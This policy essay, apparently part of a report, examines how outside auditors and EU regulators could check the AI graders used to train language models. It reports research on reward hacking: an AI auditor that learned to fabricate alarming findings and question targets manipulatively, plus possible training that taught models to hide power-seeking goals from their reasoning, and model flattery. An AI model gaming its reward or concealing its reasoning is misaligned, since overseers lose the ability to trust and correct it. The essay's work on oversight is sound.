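Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the DSA's main duties. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* sets out how. The auditor gets access to data, staff, premises and test systems, and to relevant information held by contractors. It chooses samples without interference from the platform and must justify their size. For each duty it reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

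These powers would be enough to check an error rate properly. The regulation's introductory text suggests that auditors independently reproduce a platform's accuracy figures. But the binding rules require tests of the automated system itself only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. Otherwise, the auditor can rely on tests of the platform's internal controls and on analysis of its data and records.

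The auditor also bases its criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a weak benchmark, the auditor can criticise the benchmark and still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. A platform could therefore pass with a generous definition of recall, although auditors must separately check that published figures contain no material errors or omissions that would make them misleading.

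KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 2025 audits of 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Article 15 was harder to meet, with 22% of conclusions on its main reporting duty negative, down from 31%, and another 30% positive with comments.

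In some of those comments, auditors noted that the platform's report omitted accuracy and error rates. Under the audit rules, such comments should not concern compliance itself, so it is hard to see why a platform that left out figures required by law should pass. KPMG does not name the platforms. It also carries out DSA audits, which gives it an interest in showing that they work. The improvement since 2024 could reflect better reports, more lenient auditors or four newly audited services. KPMG found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they tested each duty, so readers often can't tell whether anyone recalculated an error rate.

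DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem when it compared how auditors had checked eight platforms' rules on influencer advertising. Every platform passed, even though the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that platforms choose and pay their auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that after the consultancy FTI criticised X's handling of risks to society, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO did not reach a conclusion on any duty for which the Commission was investigating X. Other large audit firms also withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, partly because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. X may have had other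 reasons for changing auditors, which the DSA allows. But a firm that wants to keep a client can see the risk of being strict, and AI developers' auditors would face the same pressure.

### What could carry over to graders

The platforms' reports suggest that a rule for graders should require counts instead of percentages. In the earlier worked example, the developer would report that judge A accepted 760 good answers and rejected 40, and accepted 20 bad answers and rejected 180. Anyone could then calculate the false-positive rate and every other common measure. The developer would also have to explain how it chose the answers and who labelled them. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check platforms' reports before publication, which could have flagged Snapchat's impossible combination.

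A regulator would need to define a bad answer the same way for every developer. One workable definition is an answer that at least two independent experts, applying the developer's written policy, say the judge should have rejected. The auditor should review the rubric separately, because a judge can follow a bad rubric perfectly.

Breaking down the error rate by language and topic is as important for a judge as for a moderation classifier. Suppose 90% of the bad answers a judge sees are in English, and it accepts 5% of those but 30% of the bad answers in other languages. Its overall false-positive rate is 7.5%, far below the 30% rate in other languages. Testing every combination of language and topic is expensive, since ten languages and ten topics would require 20,000 labelled bad answers at 200 per combination. A developer could start with the riskiest combinations, such as medical advice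 in languages that few of its engineers read, and publish a list of those it hasn't tested.

The DSA does not require anyone outside the platform to hold a labelled test set, and the lack of one helps to explain why the reported error rates are so hard to interpret. For AI judges, an independent organisation could collect answers from several developers' models and have experts label them. Each developer would run its judge on the answers and send back the verdicts, without ever seeing the labels, which would make it harder to tune the judge to the test. Developers' policies differ, so the experts would have to label the answers separately under each policy where the differences mattered. The organisation would also need to add answers from newer models regularly.

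The DSA's database shows the value of keeping two records that should agree. A developer could publish the number of verdicts each AI judge gave in training, and an auditor could check that number against the training logs.

### Errors that nobody can appeal

The DSA's appeal rules are the hardest part of the law to apply to AI judges that train models. Users whose posts are removed usually know about it and can point out a mistake, as refused borrowers can. But nobody can appeal a training score, because no customer has yet seen the answer being scored.

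Mistakes in training are also harder to undo. A platform that loses an appeal can restore the post, but if a developer discovers a wrong verdict after training, correcting the record doesn't change what the model has already learned from it. Correcting the model might require returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating part of the run.

A developer could partly replace appeals by sending a random sample of verdicts to experts during training. In a run that graded 4,096 answers per round, reviewing 0.1% of them would mean reading about four per round, or roughly 2,000 over 500 rounds. Unlike appeals, this sample would not depend on who chose to complain, so it would give a fair estimate of the judge's error rate. It would be weak at finding rare faults, because a mistake affecting one verdict in a thousand would appear only about twice in those 2,000 reviews. So the developer could also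 let the contractors who wrote the criteria see how the judge applied them and challenge verdicts they thought were wrong.

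## Choosing an auditor and securing independence and access

No outside organisation appears to have published an audit of the graders behind a commercial model. The closest attempt so far began in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months there studying, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the systems meant to control them. Answering that fully would require examining what the graders rewarded. OpenAI's account of Apollo's access, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions, but does not mention grader prompts or scores.

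Five kinds of auditor could examine graders directly:

| Auditor | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Everything, if management agrees | The developer | What the developer approves |
| Non-profit evaluator | What it negotiates | Donors, sometimes the developer | Its own report, after redactions |
| Commercial firm | What its contract covers | Usually the developer | What its contract allows |
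| Government institute | What developers offer or the law requires | Taxpayers | Findings without confidential or dangerous details |
| Another AI | Whatever its operator gives it, in bulk | Its operator | Its operator decides |

### What each auditor can see and publish

An internal team can read the training logs without negotiating access. By reading them, OpenAI's staff discovered that graders had seen its models' reasoning, which an outsider could hardly have found. Developers tend to favour internal auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams and says third parties can confirm or supplement that work where appropriate.

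The NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, says that companies often keep internal evaluations private and may be lenient with themselves. It also says that pressure to disclose these evaluations could make them less rigorous, presumably because staff write less frankly about faults when they expect outsiders to read their work. An internal team can be as independent as banks' validators are supposed to be, but customers cannot tell whether it is.

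Non-profit evaluators can say more in public, within limits that the developer largely sets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one such arrangement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the non-profit's staff can examine a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

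The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious obstacle to a grader audit. A training judge is often a model the developer never releases, so an auditor working under these terms could test it thoroughly but not publish its error rate. OpenAI's ordinary contracts create the same problem. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat anything an assessor discovers through a non-public model as confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. An auditor of graders should therefore negotiate the right to publish error rates before starting work.

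A commercial firm may be able to hire specialists faster than a non-profit, but its client is usually the company it examines. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The arrangement may well improve OpenAI's training, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a model would learn little from it.

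Government institutes don't depend on developers for income. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. But public funding doesn't guarantee enough time or access. The UK's institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Official evaluators in the EU may get more access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, reports that draft EU rules would let them see model weights and have every level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

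### Four levels of assurance

The same auditor can reach much firmer conclusions with more time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies them to graders.

| Level | Typical audit | What it could establish about graders | What it could miss | Rough cost |
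|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying models | What the developer states about its graders | Any false or mistaken statement | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, internal records and staff interviews | Error rates of the sampled graders, and whether staff followed their own procedures | Faults outside the sample, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
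| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, detailed logs and continuous monitoring | Whether the list of graders is complete | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The same, even if the developer is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

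Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including Apollo, Transluce and METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems), so they have an interest in seeing the idea adopted.

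A useful grader audit requires at least AAL-2 access. At AAL-1, the auditor gets only attestations about training, and testing the finished model can't show which grader caused a fault. At AAL-2, the auditor could test a sample of the graders and read the inputs each one received.

Sampling is much weaker at showing that nothing is missing. If a training run has 2,000 environments and the auditor examines 100 at random, any particular environment has only a 5% chance of being included. The auditor could narrow this gap by having the developer run a script that counts the calls to each grader across all the logs. The counts would reveal no prompts or answers, so the developer would have little reason to refuse. But a developer that wanted to hide a grader could alter the logs, and ruling that out requires a higher level.

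Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. An auditor of graders could make this error by testing only the best-documented judge. The auditor could also approve each reward separately and miss the effect of combining them, as could have happened with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The audit report should state how much of training the tested graders covered and whether the auditor tested the combined reward.

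### What to ask the developer for

Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. They wrote their taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it also helps specify a grader audit.

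| Item | What the auditor needs | How the developer can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prompts and rubrics | Full text of every version used in the run | A reading room on site, with no copies taken away |
| Sampled inputs and scores | The exact text sent to each grader, and each grader's separate score, for records the auditor picks | Removal of customers' personal data |
| Reward weights | The weights at each stage and the code that combines the scores | Publication of their effects but not their values |
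| Training logs | Every grader call by environment and step, and the history of changes | Searches on the developer's machines, with a record of who looked at what |
| Rerunning the grader | The saved version, with its original settings, on answers the auditor supplies | Queries through an interface, without access to the weights |

A grader audit mostly needs black-box access to the grader but comprehensive information about how the developer used it. This combination is unusual; the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose pair black-box access with minimal information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. A developer could give an auditor deep access to the finished model and still withhold everything needed to check its graders. The main test that needs more than black-box access is the one for reward-seeking, which requires permission to fine-tune saved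 checkpoints.

Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments where a company cannot observe or influence the auditor's work, to keep it from tuning its systems to the test. Developers also have a legitimate concern that an auditor who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Companies planning a merger address this risk with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor could similarly assign different people to read each competing developer's rubrics.

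A week's access would not be enough for an audit in which two experts each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 answers. The labelling alone would take about 167 hours in total, or about ten working days for each expert. Resolving disagreements and rerunning the judge would take more time.

Auditors also need to talk freely with staff, because the engineer who built a training environment may be the only person who knows about an odd grader in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an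 approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise for an audit of graders, because the auditor can often check an engineer's account against the logs.

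### Redwood's review of OpenAI's graded reasoning

Redwood Research had much less access when it reviewed OpenAI's investigation into the graders that had accidentally seen models' reasoning. Its reviewer worked from a draft of OpenAI's post and discussions with OpenAI staff. OpenAI calls this kind of assessment a methodology review. It had used one before releasing its gpt-oss models. Outsiders recommended changes to its experiments, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

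The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. Learning that graders had seen the reasoning raised worries about deploying the affected models, and the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that extra worry. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had taught the models to leave power-seeking goals or other alarming thoughts out of their reasoning. These figures are one expert's judgement, but they are more useful than calling the evidence "reassuring", because readers can see how much doubt remained.

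The review also improved the evidence. The draft lacked information that the reviewer needed to assess key claims. The reviewer, an outsider with no power to compel answers, asked questions before publication, and OpenAI edited the post to answer all of the most important ones.

OpenAI would not disclose the scale of its reinforcement learning, which it regards as commercially sensitive. It had compared a grader that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no clear difference. But the reviewer calculated that the comparison could have missed an effect on 1% of scores, because graders with slightly different prompts might disagree about 3% of the time anyway. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, so up to 0.015% of all attempts might have received a different score because of the reasoning. Without knowing the scale of the training, the reviewer could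 not tell how many attempts that was.

That small share could still be a lot of training. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the affected part would have been up to 1.5 billion. That may be more training than in nearly all the published research on how quickly models learn to hide their reasoning. If the run was a thousandth of that size, the affected part was at most 1.5 million tokens. The public evidence doesn't show which figure is closer.

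OpenAI partly answered this concern without revealing the scale. It reported that all but one of its experiments on graded reasoning had exposed more samples to this pressure than any released model's training had. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it measured, but it did not measure whether a model stops mentioning misaligned goals in the rare cases where it otherwise would. The reviewer suspected that this behavior could change at a different speed.

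The reviewer then asked how convincing the evidence would be to readers with three different attitudes to OpenAI. The post looked very reasonable to someone who assumed that the missing facts were favourable, somewhat weaker to someone who set aside every claim made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its facts to persuade. An audit should aim to satisfy the third reader, since people who already trust the developer have little need for an audit.

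A confidential audit could have gone further. With the training logs, the auditor could have learned the true scale of the exposure and published only whether it fell within the range OpenAI had tested. The auditor could also have searched the affected attempts for alarming thoughts and measured how much the reasoning changed the grader's scores compared with their normal spread, a figure the reviewer wanted.

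### Using another AI as the auditor

AI systems could do much of this reading. A person cannot check a medical training set with 155,000 criteria, but a language model could look for criteria that reward an omission or contradict the model specification. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to analyse material too sensitive to share directly. For instance, a model that both sides approved could read OpenAI's training records and report only whether the exposure exceeded an agreed limit.

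But developers also train AI auditors with graders, and the auditors can learn to exploit those graders. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, which Anthropic published in October, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One was higher when the target's behaviour looked more concerning. The other was all or nothing, and used targets whose hidden instructions gave them a particular behaviour for the auditor to find.

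Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. The researchers sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the first reward had led to pressure for confessions and outright failures, and the second to aggressive, manipulative questioning. Such an auditor could accuse a sound judge of serious faults, and its report might look more thorough than an honest one.

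The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. Both investigators faced the same hidden behaviour, so the judge's choice presumably depended more on the quality of the work than on how alarming the target was. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, or the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these harmless targets made up half of the training. That auditor learned to run controlled experiments, varying one situation at a time and observing the target's response.

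| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0, up from 4.6 before training | 13.1 |

Its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. The auditor also did well on harder targets whose behaviour came from fine-tuning instead of hidden instructions. These results are encouraging for a small model, but the researchers had planted every fault. Rosu and Wang also cite earlier work in which current auditing systems mostly failed against models trained to resist them.

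False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rubrics contain a serious fault, and an AI auditor finds 9 of them but also flags 2% of the sound ones. It would flag about 209 rubrics, of which only 4% would be faulty. People could still read 209 rubrics far more easily than 10,000, so the AI would be useful for choosing what they read, but it should not decide which rubrics are faulty.

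Before relying on an AI auditor, whoever commissions the audit should test it on a mix of rubrics with known faults and rubrics that experts have checked, placed among the material it reviews. They should then count how many faults it catches and how many times it raises a false alarm. Like a second grading model held out of training, the auditor should come from a different supplier than the judge, and the developer should have no part in choosing or training it.

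### The AEF-1 conditions and their critics

Human auditors have their own reasons to please a developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the main attempt at a common standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 requires, at minimum, that an independent evaluator have enough technical access for the question it is studying, be free of organisational or financial control by the developer, and disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard comes with a checklist.

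The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. They would let developers redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

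Transluce's own agreement with OpenAI falls short of what that letter calls for. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information. Still, Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see some of the gaps.

In the critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are not independent enough to begin with. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. The essay also applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether full disclosure of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider materially less trust in the assessment.

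People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. That prompted a second essay, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on the standard's loopholes:

- **Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It does not ask about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
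- **Competitors.** The standard bars control by the developer under evaluation, but not expressly by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but could still do the work.
- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften its findings so that the developer will invite it back.

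The point about jobs is the strongest because the problem is so easy to fix. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist entry on simultaneous employment still read "No". The essay's evidence comes from disclosures in METR's own report, so METR evidently disclosed more than that question required. AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could apply to all of these cases. But a checklist is supposed to catch the conflicts that people forget or would prefer not to mention.

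Some arrangements already go beyond the checklist. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues require cooling-off periods at AAL-2 and above. The second essay came out on 3 December 2026, and the forum does not appear to have published a formal reply to it.

Disclosure is least able to resolve the conflict of interest created by wanting future access, because every evaluator that hopes to continue its work has that conflict. Redwood Research, for example, used its review of OpenAI to try out this kind of work and invited other developers to get in touch. Nothing suggests that this softened the review, which openly described the limits of the evidence. But OpenAI might not have shown the draft to a harsher reviewer.

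A sensible rule for a grader audit would exclude anyone who has worked for the developer or a competitor in the past two years, or is discussing a job with either. Former employees know where to look for faults, so the auditor could interview them as witnesses instead. The audit report should name any of the auditor's donors who have large stakes in AI companies and give their share of the auditor's income.

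### Pooled funding and an overseer of auditors

Changing who pays would reduce some of these conflicts. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Two AAL-2 audits a year for each of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index would cost at least $26 million a year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

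With pooled funding, an auditor no longer loses its income by upsetting one client. But the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, who share an interest in auditors who don't ask for too much. The fund would need a board that developers did not control, contributions fixed in advance, and the power to assign auditors. Developers could object to an auditor over security or a conflict of interest, but could not choose the replacement.

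The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would address the complaint that companies now choose their own assessors. It would also concentrate power, since an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its funding. Separate bodies for funding and accreditation would be safer, though slower to set up.

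Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit, and funding could not come from the developer.

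Such a body could test auditors of graders in a way that financial regulators rarely can. It could plant faults in a judge, give that same judge to several auditors, and publish how many faults each one found. That would help prevent the uneven testing seen in audits of social media platforms. Staffing the body would be difficult because the people who understand graders mostly work for developers or for the evaluators it would oversee. A small team running these tests would be a better start than a full regulator with too few experts.

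A pooled fund should come before an overseer, because an overseer will have little to compare until several auditors have examined graders. But neither can make a developer open its training logs. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can accept the auditor, pay its share and still withhold the rubrics.

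## What regulators can demand to see

A regulator can read a rubric without the developer's consent only if it has legal powers under a rule that covers the rubric. The European Union comes closest to having such a rule. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine those that refuse. None of the provisions behind these powers mentions a judge or a rubric, so whether an official could obtain a rubric depends on wording that legislators wrote with models in mind.

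### What developers must write down in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies these powers to "general-purpose" models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every major chatbot runs on one. The developer must keep the technical documentation listed in the Act's *Annex XI*, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

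Read literally, that last phrase describes the graders. Reinforcement learning optimises a model for its reward, so a complete answer for the warfarin example would list the four criteria and their weights. But the annex adds "as applicable" and lets the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk. A developer could write that it optimises its model to be helpful, honest and safe, and argue that this is enough.

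The European Commission seems to expect an answer of that kind. Its *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, recommends 400 words for the whole training process. The form's sample answer says that developers trained the model on human preferences "to align the model with human values". The form recommends another 200 words on why the developer made its main choices. StepFun could name its four kinds of grader in that space but could not include their instructions.

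Two other entries on the form come close to covering AI judges. One covers how the developer annotated its data and which models it used to generate synthetic data. A judge's verdicts are arguably annotations, although a developer could argue that they are rewards, not data. The other entry lists the models on which the new model depends, but only those the developer modified or fine-tuned to make it, so a rival's model that served as the judge would not appear.

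The AI Office sees the training entries only if it asks for them, and national authorities see them only through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model don't receive them, but the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* of the code lets these companies ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer should normally answer within 14 days, subject to protection for trade secrets. A firm building a medical assistant could reasonably ask whether the graders had any known weakness on drug interactions, but it probably couldn't get the rubric.

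Developers that sign the code must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. The commitment covers the description of training but not the judge's verdicts or the training logs, so a developer could comply and still delete the records an auditor would need to check that description.

### Reports on the most advanced models

The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must document how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Those that follow the code also send the AI Office a report before each release, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

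The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what goes into the report, including a high-level account of the training method, a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, and a description of how the model "has been used and is expected to be ...", for example in developing or evaluating other models. The code counts use by other companies as well as by the developer. So if a company's flagship model also works as a training judge, the flagship's report should include that use. Officials can then find the judge even when the reports on the models it trained don't mention it. They can't find a small reward model this way, because it would have no report of its own.

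The code is much more specific about evaluations than about training. A developer must explain how it scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, with more on request. A similar rule for training graders would take little work, but it would need to require more than five samples. Five would have had only about a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of catching the fault that affected 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training.

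Developers must also keep a detailed description of their safety measures for the AI Office. If a company uses a grader to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training counts as a safety measure, the company would have to describe it. The description might cover the safety rubric but not the rubric for ordinary medical advice.

Regulators could examine ordinary advice if it led to a serious accident. If a model covered by the code contributes to someone's death, the developer must file an initial report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include an analysis of why the model produced the harmful output. That analysis should cover a grader that rewarded answers for omitting the bleeding warning, if the developer had kept enough records to find it.

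### Demanding a rubric under Article 91

The broadest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, officials may ask a developer for its required documentation or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A judge's prompt, rubric and score files are all information, so being outside the model does not by itself exempt them.

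The word "necessary" does limit the power, because the request has to serve some question about whether the developer is obeying the Act. Suppose officials suspect that a chatbot's health answers have started to omit warnings. They could set out to check whether the developer's documentation truthfully describes what the model is designed to optimise for, and ask for:

- a list of every grader used after pre-training, with the number of scores each one gave;
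- the judge prompts, rubrics and weights used for health questions, in every version;
- 300 training records on those questions, chosen at random by a method the officials specify, with the exact text each grader received and the score it gave.

That many records would probably reveal a fault that affected 1% of them. The list of graders is just as important, because officials must specify the information they are requesting and can't do that for a grader they have never heard of.

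The developer would probably object that it had already described its training in the recommended 400 words. The Commission could reply that it can't tell whether the description is accurate without seeing what the graders rewarded. That seems a good argument, but no court has ruled on it.

The argument is easier to make about some faults than others, because the duties on systemic risk concern dangers specific to the most capable models. The code names four that every developer must assess: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A grader that trained a model to flatter users or hide its intentions could bear on manipulation or loss of control. A missing warning about ibuprofen looks more like an ordinary product defect, so unless there has been a serious incident, officials would have to rely on the general duty to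 keep accurate documentation.

The power also applies only to the model's provider. It would not normally cover a recruitment company such as Mercor, whose contractors write rubrics. Officials would have to get the contractors' work from the provider, which might have the finished rubrics but not the drafts or the contractors' objections.

### Testing the judge under Article 92

An official can't tell from a judge's prompt how often the judge is wrong, so they would also want to run the judge. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the AI Office's power to evaluate a model, which it may use when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

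Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, officials may request access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, as well as the ability to change the system's state while they use it. Their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and may go further.

A training engineer can typically read the judge's instructions, run the judge on a new answer and search the logs. With the same access, officials could do most of the audit described in earlier sections. They could do it unobserved, because the Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its work.

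The regulation requires developers to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are necessary for the evaluation. A developer could argue that a separate judge is not an element of the model, because the judge doesn't run when a customer asks a question and deleting it would leave the product unchanged.

The European Commission's own guidelines (2025) give this argument some support. They describe reward models as "auxiliary" models and do not require developers to count the computing power used to train them. However, that passage deals only with measuring the size of a training run and doesn't decide what an investigator may inspect.

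The guidelines also contain an argument for the other side. They count everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as development of the same model. StepFun's judge began as an earlier version of the model it trains, so the two might legally be the same model if they came from one pre-training run. The argument isn't needed for *DeepSeek-V4*, because the model being trained is its own judge.

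Regulators can also learn about the judges by demanding source code. A rule-based checker is code, and the training software has to contain the formula that combines the scores and may also contain the judge's prompt. The Act does not distinguish between the code that runs the model and the code that trained it, though a developer could argue that it means only the code that runs the model.

On balance, the Commission has a strong case for access when the judge shares its origins with the model, and an uncertain one when the judge is a separate reward model. An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does, so a court would probably start with the Act's words "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Officials may be able to avoid this dispute if a commercial model served as the judge. They could obtain the prompt and version under Article 91 and run the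 same judge through its supplier, as long as the supplier still offered that version.

### A judge that nobody outside the company can buy

Officials would have a simpler case if the judge were itself a model covered by the Act. The Act applies to models "placed on the market". Under the European Commission's guidelines, that includes a model that never leaves the developer's servers, if the company couldn't supply a product or service to others without it. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. A chatbot company could hardly offer its current product without the judges that trained it, so they seem to fit this description.

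Developers have two good replies. The first is that the Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and training another model is plainly development. The Commission could answer that this exception covers models on their way to the market, not permanent internal judges. The second is that a judge running in a California data centre has never been on the EU market. The guidelines say only that such cases need individual assessment.

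The judge itself must also be general-purpose. The guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, which is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data. Most language models used as judges are larger than that. But the guidelines exclude a model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, however much computing power was used to train it. A network that only produces scores would probably be excluded for the same reason.

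| Type of grader | Covered as a model in its own right? | Best way for an EU official to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | No, it is ordinary code | Request the source code |
| Reward model that outputs one number | Probably not | Request its training comparisons and scores |
| Language model that can do little except grade | Probably not | Request its prompt, rubrics and scores |
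| Developer's own general model, used only internally | Arguable | Request information, then seek access to run it |
| Another company's commercial model | Yes, if its supplier sells it in the EU | Get the prompt from the developer and run the judge through its supplier |
| The trained model itself | Yes | Seek access to saved versions from the training run |

Regulating the judge as a model would be of limited help, because its documentation would explain only how its maker trained it. The rubric, the weights and the verdicts belong to the training of a different model, so officials would still have to request them from the company that used the judge.

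### How the EU's powers work in practice

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

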